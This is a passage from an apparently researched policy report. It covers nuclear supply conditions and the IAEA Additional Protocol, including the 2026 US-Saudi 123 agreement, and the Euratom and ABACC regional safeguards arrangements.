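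American conditions depend on the "123 agreement", named after section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2026), the United States must conclude one before it exports reactors, their critical parts or reactor fuel. Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann (2025), in *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*, count 25 such agreements, covering 49 countries as well as the IAEA and Euratom.

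Section 123 sets nine conditions. For example, a non-nuclear-weapon state must have comprehensive safeguards and must get American consent before it enriches or reprocesses material supplied under the agreement. The Additional Protocol is not among the nine. In December 2019, Congress added a weaker requirement in section 1264 of the annual defence act.

Before Congress can review a 123 agreement, the president must submit an assessment of the risk that it will help spread nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026), section 1264 bars the president from submitting this assessment for certain governments that have not concluded an Additional Protocol. The president can lift the bar by sending Congress a report that justifies going ahead. Congress then has 90 days of continuous session to review the agreement,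 which takes effect unless a joint resolution against it becomes law. The president can veto that resolution, so opponents may need a two-thirds majority in both houses to block the agreement.

American law is much stricter about a buyer without comprehensive safeguards than about one without the Additional Protocol. The president can exempt an agreement from the safeguards requirement, which is one of the nine conditions, but both houses of Congress then have to approve the agreement. If the buyer lacks only the Protocol, the president has to explain why, but the agreement can take effect without a vote.

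| Rule | What it covers | What the buyer needs | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, Article III | Nuclear material and specially designed equipment | Safeguards on the supplied items | Binds all treaty members |
| Suppliers Group, 1992 | Trigger-list items | Comprehensive agreement in force | Only through national law |
| Australia, 2005 | Uranium | Comprehensive agreement and Protocol | Government policy |
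| Suppliers Group, 2011 | Enrichment and reprocessing technology | Comprehensive agreement, plus a Protocol in force or, pending this, an approved regional arrangement | Only through national law |
| US section 1264, 2019 | New 123 agreements | Protocol, unless the president reports to Congress | US law, with a waiver |

### The Emirates agreement

In its 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates went well beyond these minimum conditions. It agreed to ratify an Additional Protocol and separately gave up enrichment and reprocessing, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance*. Supporters call this the "gold standard".

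An ordinary 123 agreement restricts enrichment of US-supplied material, but it does not stop the buyer from getting a plant and uranium elsewhere. Under its agreement with the Emirates, the United States may end cooperation if the country has any enrichment or reprocessing plant, whoever built it. This also makes the inspectors' work easier. In most NPT countries they have to establish whether an enrichment plant is declared and peaceful, whereas in the Emirates the discovery of any such plant would be grounds for ending cooperation.

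A note attached to the agreement also says that the Emirates' terms shall be "no less favorable" than those the United States gives other countries in the Middle East. If a neighbour gets a better deal, the Emirates can ask for consultations on changing its own. The ban therefore depends partly on what the United States accepts elsewhere, and the 2026 US agreement with Saudi Arabia requires neither the ban nor the Protocol.

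### Who accepted the Protocol, and who bought without it

The Emirates is the clearest case of a state that accepted the Protocol as part of a supply deal. It signed in April 2009, a month before the final version of the American agreement, and brought the Protocol into force in December 2010. The American demand may not have been decisive, because the Emirati government had already promised in an April 2008 policy paper to accept the Protocol and renounce enrichment and reprocessing. The country was new to nuclear power and wanted exporters to trust it, so it may have been offering what it expected them to ask for.

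India also promised a Protocol when it sought its exemption from the 1992 rule.

Other countries made agreements or bought reactors without a Protocol in force. Argentina and Brazil concluded 123 agreements with the United States soon after the IAEA approved the model text in 1997. Belarus and Egypt bought their nuclear power stations from Russia.

The overall figures also give little evidence that trade conditions led states to adopt the Protocol. The number of states with a Protocol grew faster before the 2011 rule than after it. The rule may still have had some effect, since the most willing states may have joined first, but most of the growth must have had other causes.

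### Buyers and rival sellers

A supply condition affects only governments that want to buy something, so states that do not want a reactor or can build their own can ignore it. North Korea completed its plutonium reactor without meeting any exporter's conditions, and Khan's customers bought on the black market. Brazil could refuse the Protocol more easily because it already had its own enrichment technology.

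This objection is a good reason not to rely on supply conditions alone. Such conditions still apply when a country without a nuclear industry decides to build one, which is a useful time to widen inspections. An exporter has the most influence before it signs the contract. Later it can threaten to withhold fuel or parts, but that puts its own business and the customer's electricity at risk.

Rival exporters are a more serious problem. If the United States insists on the Protocol and Russia does not, a customer can buy a Russian reactor, and the United States gets neither the sale nor the Protocol's inspections. The US National Academies noted in 2023 that American conditions could complicate negotiations with more than sixty countries that had not ratified the Protocol. Russia sold reactors to two such countries, Belarus and Egypt, and broke no rule the exporters shared, since both buyers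 had comprehensive safeguards agreements.

The argument is weaker for enrichment technology. Russia and China have accepted the 2011 guideline, and the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for tighter controls, points out that they also have a commercial reason for restraint. Russia's Rosatom prefers to sell reactors with a lifetime supply of fuel, and a customer that enriches its own uranium might not need that fuel. Relaxing the conditions does not guarantee sales either. By September 2026, eighteen years after India's exemption, no American company had sold India a reactor.

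An exporter may also be able to influence a rival's sale. South Korea won the contract for the Emirates' reactors in December 2009, but needed US cooperation because its reactor design included American technology. The United States could not have influenced the sale of a Russian design in the same way.

Many developing countries object to the exporters' conditions on principle, arguing that Article IV of the NPT promises them the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology and that a group they do not belong to should not add terms. China, although a member of the Suppliers Group, sponsored resolutions on peaceful uses at the UN General Assembly in 2021, 2022 and 2024 that gave these complaints a new forum. According to Maletta and colleagues, the resolutions passed with increasing support. The United States replies that Article IV gives no one an unconditional right to a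 transfer, and that the supplier may judge whether a sale fits the treaty's aims. The Suppliers Group says its members have refused few NPT parties, though this is its own assessment.

The American reading seems right about individual sales, since the treaty does not require any particular seller to accept a particular customer. But the complaint is stronger against a Protocol condition than against the 1992 rule, because a government that refused the Protocol would lose access to trade even though refusing breaks no treaty obligation.

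A joint rule would remove much of the advantage of undercutting other exporters, but the exporters can adopt such a rule only by consensus. Any member that lacks a Protocol, or wants to sell to countries without one, can therefore block the rule until it gets an exception.

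## Saudi Arabia: a supply deal without the Additional Protocol

Talks on nuclear trade between the United States and Saudi Arabia stalled repeatedly over more than a decade because Saudi Arabia would not accept the Additional Protocol or give up enrichment and reprocessing. In July 2026 the two governments signed a 123 agreement that requires neither. A separate safeguards text takes the Protocol's place, with some of the same inspection rules, but they apply only where the two countries work together.

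### Sixteen years under a small quantities protocol

The IAEA's published text shows that its Board approved Saudi Arabia's comprehensive safeguards agreement on 16 June 2005, that Saudi Arabia signed it the same day, and that it entered into force on 13 January 2009. Saudi Arabia had joined the NPT in October 1988, so the agreement took effect almost nineteen years late. Several accounts of the supply deal misdate the agreement. The Arms Control Association writes that Riyadh negotiated it in 2024, and Reuters' *UN nuclear watchdog chief* calls it recent.

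The 2024 change concerned the small quantities protocol, which had entered into force with the safeguards agreement and suspended most of that agreement's provisions. The Board approved Saudi Arabia's protocol a few months before it replaced the standard text with a stricter version, so Saudi Arabia got the more lenient terms.

Saudi Arabia's nuclear plans soon exceeded the limits of its small quantities protocol. A 2017 national plan called for two large power reactors, and an Argentine company built a research reactor. Ahmad (2024), a researcher at King Saud University, pointed out that the original protocol still applied. The energy minister told the IAEA's General Conference in September 2023 that the kingdom would give it up, according to World Nuclear News' *Saudi Arabia reiterates plans for nuclear energy*. He made the formal request in July 2024, and the protocol ended on 31 December,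 according to the IAEA's *An agreement by Exchange of Letters with the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*.

Saudi Arabia probably made the decision because its research reactor was finished and needed fuel. It cannot have been reacting to the IAEA's refusal to draw conclusions about states with the old protocol, because the minister announced the decision before the IAEA announced that refusal.

### From the first talks to Congress

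The Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) traces the nuclear talks to a 2008 memorandum. The Biden administration later offered nuclear cooperation as part of a package in which Saudi Arabia would recognise Israel, but the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the wars that followed derailed that package. The second Trump administration revived the nuclear part as a separate deal.

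| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | The two governments declare their negotiations complete |
| About 24 November 2025 | The president reports to Congress that the deal will not require the Protocol |
| 16 July 2026 | He determines that the agreement poses no unreasonable risk |
| 20 and 22 July | The American and Saudi energy ministers sign |
| 24 August | The agreement goes to Congress |
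| October | Both governments ask the IAEA to carry out the inspections |
| 18 November | The IAEA's Board approves the safeguards text, according to diplomats |
| 13 or 14 December | Congressional review is due to end |

The November 2025 report was the waiver that section 1264 of the 2019 defence act allows. With it, the president dropped the Additional Protocol as a condition of supply eight months before the signing.

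Congress could still block the agreement. House Democrats introduced a resolution against it in September (Zengerle, 2026, *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*), and Senators Jeff Merkley and Edward Markey introduced another on 15 October. Recesses moved the end of the 90-day review from 22 November to mid-December.

The Senate had not voted by the start of December. WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*, an Associated Press report, gave Thursday 3 December as the earliest date for a vote, and aides from both parties expected a close result. According to Jewish Insider's *Merkley, Markey move to force vote on Saudi nuclear deal* (2026), Merkley himself said the House, which would also have to pass the resolution, could not act in time.

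Even after the review, the agreement takes effect only when the two governments exchange letters. President Trump says he will not complete it unless Saudi Arabia joins the Abraham Accords, the 2020 framework under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The agreement contains no such condition, and Saudi Arabia wants a path to a Palestinian state before it joins. This dispute, which is unrelated to inspections, may keep the agreement from taking effect.

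The Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January. According to the Arab Gulf States Institute's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), they could make the agreement hard to carry out. Congress could, for example, forbid exports until Saudi Arabia accepts the Protocol, though such a law would have to survive a veto. Congress once similarly tied export licences for China to a certificate of good behaviour.

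### The safeguards text and the Protocol

In the agreement, "covered sites" are the places where American and Saudi nuclear work takes place. The comparison below relies on the Arms Control Association's reading of the text and on the passages Reuters quotes.

| | Additional Protocol | US-Saudi safeguards text |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | The whole country | Covered sites |
| Buildings to declare | Every building on each nuclear site | Buildings where joint work takes place |
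| Equipment makers | All that make the listed items | Only work related to the deal |
| Uranium mines and ore plants | Declared and open to visits | Apparently left out if Saudi Arabia runs them alone |
| Plans for the next ten years | Yes | Yes |
| First declaration | Within 180 days, then yearly updates | Within 180 days, then yearly updates |
| Notice of a visit | 24 hours, or two if inspectors are already on site | The same |
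| Environmental samples | At declared sites and at undeclared places | At covered sites |
| If a question remains | Inspectors may go to an undeclared place to take samples | Both governments consult the IAEA |

The two texts are similar for covered sites, where inspectors get much more than the comprehensive agreement would give them. The safeguards text must be in place before any joint nuclear work begins, so a delay in finalizing it would hold up trade rather than inspections.

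The texts differ most over undeclared places. If satellite images raised questions about a warehouse in the Saudi desert, the US-Saudi text would give the IAEA no evident right to go there. The two governments promise to consult the Agency "without delay" about how to resolve the question, but they do not promise access. The IAEA would have to rely on a special inspection under the comprehensive agreement, the procedure North Korea refused in 1993. In Iran, inspectors used the Protocol to reach an undeclared warehouse at Turquzabad.

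The American risk assessment sent to Congress mentions reports of an undeclared nuclear site near al-Uyaynah, on which the Saudi government declined to comment. It also notes Saudi Arabia's denial that China had helped build a plant to process uranium ore. Neither report proves a violation, and the Arms Control Association says there is no evidence of one. But the Protocol would have given the IAEA a routine way to check such reports.

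IAEA head Rafael Grossi described broader coverage when he told the Board that inspectors would have access to "any sites for conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing", according to Gulf News' *UN watchdog welcomes safeguards in US-Saudi civilian nuclear agreement*. But the text quoted by the Arms Control Association covers such work only when it is "undertaken pursuant to the Nuclear Cooperation Agreement". If Saudi Arabia built a plant alone, or with China, that wording would not cover it, and only the comprehensive safeguards agreement would apply.

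Without a Protocol, Saudi Arabia also cannot receive the IAEA's broader conclusion, however well the visits go.

### A possible route to enrichment

Trump and his UN ambassador, Michael Waltz, have both said there will be no enrichment on Saudi soil, according to the Washington Examiner's *If the Saudis want a nuclear arsenal* (2026). The agreement does not authorise any at once, but it sets out how the two governments could get there:

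1. When the agreement takes effect, they begin a two-year study of whether enrichment makes commercial sense and what risks it would carry.
2. If both then agree in writing, an enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium to 5 per cent.
3. A second study could raise the limit to 20 per cent.

The limits matter less than the figures suggest, because most of the effort of enrichment goes into the first few per cent. Uranium that contains 1 kg of uranium-235 gets much lighter as a plant removes the rest:

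| Enrichment | Uranium containing 1 kg of uranium-235 | Share of the work needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 141 kg | 0 |
| 5% | 20 kg | about 78% |
| 20% | 5 kg | about 92% |
| 90% | 1.1 kg | 100% |

(The shares use the standard formula for separation work. They assume that the plant strips natural uranium down to 0.3 per cent and that leftovers from the later steps go back in at natural strength.)

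Inspectors at the plant should notice any attempt to enrich uranium beyond 20 per cent there. A small hidden plant fed with uranium already enriched to that level would be harder to find, and the lack of access to undeclared sites would matter most in that case.

The United States could build and run the enrichment plant as a "black box" to keep the technology secret, but the Arms Control Association doubts that this would work. Information could leak during the study or through the details a Saudi regulator needs, and the Saudi government could seize the plant if relations broke down. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment alone or with another partner after ten years if the study goes against it. The administration has classified two letters accompanying the agreement that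 may settle these points.

The exporters' 2011 guideline would also be an obstacle to supplying an American enrichment plant. Washington could argue that a text approved by the IAEA's Board meets the guideline's alternative to a Protocol. That reading is possible but strained, since the exporters had Argentina and Brazil's joint inspections in mind and Saudi Arabia has nothing similar. The risk assessment also acknowledges that Saudi Arabia lacks comprehensive export controls, which the guideline also requires. It does not discuss the Protocol requirement.

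### The case for the deal and the objections

In the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026), Energy Secretary Chris Wright says the two texts uphold "the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation". An unnamed official told the Associated Press, more narrowly, that the deal contains every term the Atomic Energy Act requires. That looks right, since the Act does not require the Protocol. Wright's claim is hard to accept because the Emirates agreed to both the Protocol and a ban on enrichment.

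The administration's better argument, made by Secretary of State Marco Rubio, is that the deal keeps Saudi Arabia from building its programme with Russia or China. Saudi Arabia had asked Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies to bid for its first two reactors, and the exporters' joint rules would let any of them sell without requiring the Additional Protocol. The plan under the new agreement is to build American-designed AP1000 reactors worth tens of billions of dollars, according to The Straits Times' *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*. If the United States had insisted on the Protocol, it might have lost that order.

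Merkley replies that Russia and China also support the Protocol. This is unconvincing for reactors, since Russia sold them to Belarus and Egypt without the Protocol. His argument is much stronger for enrichment, because both countries accepted the 2011 guideline and neither has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology. The fear of losing business to rivals may therefore justify dropping the Protocol for reactors, but it does little to justify also offering a path to enrichment.

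Grossi called the inspection terms "a very satisfactory outcome" for this agreement. He also said the Protocol "provides more access" and that he hoped Saudi Arabia might adopt it one day. Reuters notes that he is running for UN secretary-general and needs the United States at least not to oppose him, which is a reason to discount the praise a little. Still, his two remarks are consistent, because he cannot make Saudi Arabia sign a Protocol and his alternative to this text was the comprehensive agreement alone.

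Opponents are concerned about Saudi intentions. In 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would follow "as soon as possible". According to the Cato Institute, a US intelligence assessment of September 2026 found that Riyadh had not ruled out nuclear weapons. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, called the idea of purely peaceful use "an adorable thought". His colleague John Cornyn answers that IAEA monitoring would reveal any other use. It probably would at covered sites, but his argument also relies on access to other sites, which the text of the agreement does not provide.

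Some of the opposition's claims go too far. The American nuclear agreements with Argentina and Brazil did not include the Protocol, so Markey was wrong to say that every agreement since 1997 had. The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. Merkley has read the classified letters and sees no reason to hide them, and some Republicans are also uneasy about them. Until the administration publishes the letters, the public cannot know exactly what the two governments have agreed about enrichment.

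### How to tell whether the norm has weakened

The Arms Control Association calls the deal a dangerous precedent. There is some reason to doubt this, because the Emirates accepted the Protocol in 2009, only a year after the exporters made an exception for India. But India was outside the NPT, and Argentina and Brazil, which also received an exception, had their joint inspectors. Saudi Arabia is an ordinary member of the treaty with no such arrangement, so other ordinary members can more easily ask for the same terms.

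The Carnegie Endowment points to the two buyers that critics name most often: the Emirates, which could now invoke the clause in its own agreement about neighbours' terms, and South Korea, which also wants enrichment and reprocessing. Both already have Protocols in force, so if they asked for Saudi terms, the American restrictions on enrichment would weaken but inspectors would keep their access. A request from Egypt, which has no Protocol, would be much clearer evidence that the Saudi deal was weakening the Protocol as a condition of supply.

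The American administration says it has up to 20 future agreements in preparation, according to Jewish Insider. Most will presumably be with countries that accepted the Protocol long ago, so including it will require nothing new of those buyers. Agreements with countries that have not accepted it are also worth watching, especially any that reuse the Saudi safeguards text.

It would be more serious if Russia or China sold enrichment equipment under its own substitute for the Additional Protocol and cited the American example. A slower rise in the number of Protocols would be weaker evidence, because the rise had already slowed before the deal.

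Some developments would point the other way, such as Congress making the Protocol a condition of actual exports or Saudi Arabia concluding one after all. The country would already be preparing much of the same information for the covered sites, so the Protocol would add only modest paperwork. Letting inspectors into places it had not declared would be the larger concession.

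## Euratom and ABACC: regional inspectors as partners of the IAEA

Saudi Arabia, Argentina and Brazil all made nuclear agreements with the United States without accepting the Additional Protocol, but of the three, only Argentina and Brazil inspect each other. Their joint agency, ABACC (the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials), checks nuclear plants in both countries alongside the IAEA, as Euratom does in the European Union. ABACC and Euratom are the only regional inspectorates the IAEA has accepted as partners.

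### What "together" allows

Article III of the NPT lets states conclude safeguards agreements "individually or together", wording the drafters chose to suit Euratom's members. The phrase allows several states to sign one agreement, which must still be with the IAEA, but it does not mention regional inspectors. Euratom's members therefore had to negotiate any role for their own inspectors.

An older IAEA rule allowed another inspectorate to replace the IAEA in some cases. The 1968 version of INFCIRC/66, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), let the IAEA end its safeguards on some material sent from one country to another. The material had to be under another inspectorate's safeguards in the receiving country, and the IAEA had to accept those safeguards as well as find them "generally consistent" with its own. IAEA safeguards resumed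 only if the material came back. The first American draft of the NPT, which accepted safeguards by the IAEA "or an equivalent system", would have applied a similar idea to whole countries. The IAEA agreed to no such arrangement with Euratom or ABACC.

### Euratom and the charge of self-inspection

Euratom's founding treaty took effect in 1958, ten years before the NPT opened for signature, and Euratom inspectors were already visiting plants when the NPT talks began. Critics have called Euratom's work self-inspection.

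The label is partly unfair to Euratom, because its inspectors work for the European institutions, not for the government whose plants they visit. Euratom's rules also bind companies directly, and the European Commission can punish companies that break them. In 1990 it put a fuel plant at Lingen in West Germany under outside administration for four months. The IAEA has no comparable power over any company.

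But the critics had a point about what Euratom checked. Its inspectors checked that nuclear material went to the use its owner had declared, so France, a founding member that was making nuclear weapons, broke no Euratom rule by declaring material for military use. Only the NPT gave Euratom the further task of checking that its other members diverted nothing to weapons.

Euratom could also keep quiet about failures. In November 1968 about 200 tonnes of uranium concentrate disappeared from a ship sailing from Antwerp to Genoa, and most accounts say it went to Israel. Officials learned that the cargo had never arrived, but the public did not hear of the loss until 1977.

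### Agreeing the terms before ratifying

When Euratom's members signed the NPT, they set the condition that a "verification agreement" had to define the safeguards in a way that left their own rights and duties, and those of Euratom, unaffected. The preamble to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* (1973), known as INFCIRC/193, records this condition.

The talks with the IAEA ran from late 1971 to mid-1972, and the parties signed in Brussels on 5 April 1973. Seven states took part. Denmark and Ireland, which had just joined the European Community, had ratified the NPT years earlier. The other five (Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany) ratified it together only on 2 May 1975, three days before its first review conference.

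Even with the text already signed, they missed the deadline of 2 November 1976, eighteen months after ratification. The agreement entered into force about sixteen weeks later, on 21 February 1977. The entry clause helps to explain the delay, because the agreement could start only when the IAEA had received notices from Euratom and all seven governments, so the date depended on the last notice to arrive.

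Japan watched these talks closely because, if the IAEA sent fewer inspectors to West German plants than to Japanese ones, Japan's companies would bear more disruption than their competitors. In 1967 it had joined Euratom's non-nuclear members in opposing inspections that applied only to non-nuclear states, according to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*. Japan settled the main terms in 1975 and ratified in June 1976. Its agreement took effect on 2 December 1977, six days before the deadline.

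The charge of self-inspection applies more to Japan than to Euratom, because Japanese inspectors worked for the government of the country they inspected. The IAEA therefore required Japan to match Euratom's standard before granting it similar terms.

### How the two teams share an inspection

Under INFCIRC/193, Euratom collects reports from operators, keeps the central accounts of nuclear material and reports changes in stocks to the IAEA every month. Before an inspection, Euratom tells the IAEA how many items Euratom inspectors will check and what the items contain, so that the IAEA can decide whether to attend. If it does, the two teams inspect at the same time.

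The most controversial part is Article 14 of the attached protocol, under which the IAEA is supposed to observe Euratom's inspectors at work wherever that is enough to achieve its purpose. The detailed arrangements for each plant can also assign IAEA inspectors their own work. During a visit, they may step in if they find this "essential and urgent" and nobody could have foreseen the need. Samples for both teams normally come from the same randomly chosen batches. Afterwards, Euratom gives the IAEA its working papers if the IAEA attended, or an inspection report if it did not.

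The IAEA and Euratom also agree in advance on the maximum inspection effort the IAEA will use at each plant. This cap applies only while Euratom does its part, including sending its reports and carrying out its own inspections. If Euratom stopped, a liaison committee would have to meet quickly.

The agreement treats the member states in some ways as a single country. They share one small allowance of exempt material, including 1 kg of plutonium and enriched uranium, whereas seven separate agreements would have exempted 7 kg. A state normally has to notify the IAEA before it exports nuclear material, so that the IAEA can check and seal it. In return for the smaller allowance, transfers within the Community, which includes France, are exempt from this check. Used fuel could therefore go from a West German reactor to a French reprocessing plant without an IAEA check on departure, while Japanese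 fuel sent to the same plant had to be checked first.

Observing the other agency's inspectors was a poor use of an inspector's time, and elsewhere the two teams duplicated each other's work. In April 1992 the IAEA and Euratom agreed on a "New Partnership Approach". Under its main rule, "one job, one person", one inspector from either agency would do a task that had previously occupied two. The agencies would also share instruments, laboratories and training. Each still had to be able to reach its own conclusion, which is harder with shared equipment because the IAEA needs its own way to check that data from a Euratom camera are genuine.

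Euratom's *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* (1999) lists thirteen states as parties, together with Euratom and the IAEA. They signed in September 1998, but the Protocol took effect for all of them only on 30 April 2004, again because everyone had to wait for the last to ratify. The Protocol also showed the limits of relying on a regional partner. Euratom deals with nuclear material, and a factory that makes centrifuge parts may have none, so the governments themselves had to supply much of the new information the Protocol required.

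### How Argentina and Brazil came to inspect each other

In Oliveira (2014), ABACC staff recall that Argentina and Brazil each concluded they would have to develop nuclear technology independently or go without it. Both built enrichment plants that outside inspectors could not visit. Argentina announced its plant in 1983, and Brazil announced its own success at enrichment in 1987, after years of secret work by its navy. Neither country belonged to the NPT, which both considered discriminatory.

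The rivalry eased after civilian governments replaced the military ones. From 1987 the two presidents, Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney, invited each other to see these plants. Nuclear Engineering International dates the formal steps:

- In November 1990, at Foz do Iguaçu, the two countries created a common system of accounts and began inspecting each other.
- In July 1991, at Guadalajara in Mexico, they set up ABACC and renounced nuclear explosives of every kind.
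- In December 1991 they and ABACC signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. It has a small permanent staff in Rio de Janeiro, but most of its inspectors are specialists who work for nuclear organisations at home and travel when ABACC needs them. They know how such plants run, and they have an interest in detecting violations because their country would be the most threatened by a neighbour's bomb. But an inspector whose own laboratory is due for inspection soon also has a reason to be lenient.

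### The four-party agreement

The agreement with the IAEA, INFCIRC/435, entered into force on 4 March 1994. It borrows a good deal from Euratom's, but the Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), an unofficial copy of the text, differs in several places:

| | Euratom agreement, 1973 | Four-party agreement, 1991 |
|---|---|---|
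| Activities covered | All peaceful nuclear activities | All nuclear activities |
| Plant designs | Both agencies examine them jointly | Each agency examines them |
| Routine inspections | The IAEA watches where that is enough | The two work jointly where feasible |
| Agreed inspection effort | A maximum for each plant | The normal amount for each plant |
| Exempt material | One allowance for all the states | One allowance for each state |
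| Naval reactor fuel | Outside safeguards while in military use | Under "special procedures" |

On the whole, the later agreement leaves the IAEA more independent. It has no rule that limits IAEA inspectors to observing. It also makes Japan's earlier demand a general principle by requiring the IAEA to treat ABACC no less favourably than other systems with comparable "functional independence and technical effectiveness".

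Argentina and Brazil accepted these inspections before joining the NPT, which Argentina did in February 1995 and Brazil in September 1998. They did not have to negotiate a new agreement, because in June 1995 the IAEA's Board allowed the staff to confirm by exchange of letters that the existing one also satisfied Article III of the NPT. The IAEA completed the exchange with Argentina on 18 March 1997. The IAEA's *Agreement of 13 December 1991 between the Republic of Argentina* (2000) contains the Brazilian letters, which took effect on 20 September 1999.

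The letters also removed a weakness in the original agreement, which would have ended if the two countries had left their bilateral accord. The agreement now continues for each country as long as that country belongs to the accord, the NPT or the Latin American treaty of Tlatelolco.

All these states knew what inspections would involve before they joined the NPT, but they did not all let inspectors in at the same stage:

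| | Terms agreed | Joined the NPT | Agreement in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Euratom members | April 1973 | May 1975 | February 1977 |
| Japan | 1975 | June 1976 | December 1977 |
| Argentina | December 1991 | February 1995 | March 1994 |
| Brazil | December 1991 | September 1998 | March 1994 |

Argentina and Brazil both accepted full safeguards before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although the treaty did not make this a condition of admission. Brazil had been under full safeguards for four and a half years when it joined. Strictly speaking, Argentina's letters confirming that its existing safeguards agreement satisfied the treaty came seven months after its deadline, but the delay had no practical effect because inspectors were already at work.

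### The covered centrifuges

In 2004 Brazil was preparing to open an enrichment plant at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro. It had put panels around the centrifuges and would not let IAEA inspectors see them. Brazil said it was protecting its own design from industrial spies. Some foreign commentators suspected it was hiding technology that had come from abroad.

The four-party agreement gave Brazil some support. Under Article 44, a state can ask for a special accounting area around a step that involves "technologically, industrially or commercially sensitive information". (The Euratom text mentions only commercially sensitive information.) Inspectors then measure everything that enters and leaves the area. As at South Africa's enrichment plants, the amount of uranium-235 leaving should match the amount entering, so inspectors can account for the declared uranium without seeing a centrifuge.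 But the IAEA had good reason to want more than these measurements, because inspectors would miss uranium that the operator fed in through an unreported pipe. They might also miss a change in the connections between machines, which could let the plant enrich uranium further between visits.

By the end of November 2004 the two sides had reached a compromise that let inspectors see the pipes, valves and connections around the centrifuges, but not the machines themselves. This covered the most obvious ways of cheating, though inspectors would have learned more about how much the plant could produce from a full view. The IAEA had to be satisfied with its own access, so Argentina's share in the inspections did not settle the matter.

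### Fuel for a submarine

Brazil's next request is harder because the fuel is for a conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarine that the country wants to build. International Business Times points out that such submarines operate beyond the reach of IAEA inspectors.

Article 13 of the four-party agreement allows nuclear material to be used for submarine propulsion under special procedures. The conditions are much like those in the 1971 model agreement's exception for non-explosive military uses. The arrangement between Brazil and the IAEA covers matters such as timing and reporting. It cannot require the IAEA to approve the submarine or Brazil to disclose secrets about it.

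The talks have moved slowly, as the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) describes. Brazil announced in December 2021 that it wanted to begin them and sent a proposal in May 2022. The IAEA replied that autumn with its own proposal, designed to protect sensitive information. By November 2024 Brazil had supplied updated designs for a land-based prototype reactor, and inspectors from the IAEA and ABACC had checked the construction site, using a procedure worked out with Brazil to keep its secrets. But there was still no arrangement, and the IAEA expected technical talks to continue "for the foreseeable future". Brazil (2026) told the NPT review conference in May that consultations were continuing.

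Because Brazil has refused the Additional Protocol, it is not bound by the Protocol's duty to report certain nuclear work. The report describes a case in which the IAEA had to rely on France's duty instead. After press reports in March 2024 that France would go on helping with Brazil's submarine, the IAEA wrote to the French government under France's own Protocol. France replied more than five months later that it was helping only with the conventional parts.

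Brazil says the fuel will be low-enriched uranium and poses no proliferation risk. Low-enriched uranium is anything enriched to below 20 per cent, and fuel close to that limit has already had most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. The risk depends on the enrichment level Brazil chooses and on whether inspectors can measure the fuel before it enters the reactor and when it comes out, perhaps years later.

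InDepthNews argues that exempting naval fuel creates a two-tier system, and it traces the exemption to Italy and West Germany, which pressed in 1967–68 to limit safeguards to peaceful activities. This is a strong objection to the NPT, but Brazil did not invent the exemption, and its agreement keeps naval fuel under a form of safeguards, whereas Euratom's would remove it from safeguards. ABACC also lets Argentina take part in the technical talks, while no neighbour has a comparable role in Australia's plan to acquire nuclear submarines.

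Neither Brazil nor Argentina has signed an Additional Protocol. Brazil told the 2026 conference that the Protocols are "voluntary, sovereign instruments" and that any strengthening of safeguards should take account of arrangements that already work. Argentina could presumably sign one alone, since a Protocol is a separate agreement. But it would then be under wider inspection than Brazil, so each country's refusal makes it easier for the other to refuse.

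### Does a regional inspectorate replace the IAEA?

Both agreements reserve the final judgement for the IAEA. They say that the IAEA has "the right and the obligation" (INFCIRC/193 omits the second "the") to ensure safeguards on all the material they cover, and that its checks must include "independent measurements and observations". Several other terms made the partnerships acceptable:

- The regional agency must be technically competent and independent of the plants it inspects.
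- The IAEA receives the regional agency's accounts and inspection reports and can ask for more detail.
- The IAEA takes account of the regional agency's work when it plans its own, but any reduction depends on that work continuing.
- The Board keeps its usual powers over each individual state.

Neither text sets a minimum standard for competence or independence, such as a number of inspectors or years of experience, so the IAEA has to judge. It had little freedom to reject Euratom, because West Germany and Italy would not have ratified without an acceptable role for it.

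A regional inspectorate therefore substitutes for the IAEA in some of the daily work, but not as a whole. If a Euratom inspector weighs a container and nobody from the IAEA repeats the measurement, the Euratom inspector has replaced an IAEA inspector for that task. How much this matters depends on who chooses the containers. Suppose a store holds 100 containers of uranium and somebody has emptied ten. A team that opens 20 at random has a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one empty. If the regional inspectors collude with the operator and choose only full ones, the chance is zero, even if an IAEA inspector watches every measurement.

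Now suppose that the IAEA picks just five containers itself. Its chance of finding an empty one is:

1 − (90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.42

If the IAEA chooses again every quarter which containers to check, and nobody refills the containers, the chance of detection over a year rises to about 88 per cent. The IAEA can therefore leave most of the measuring to a partner and still have a serious chance of exposing any dishonesty, provided the IAEA itself chooses what to check.

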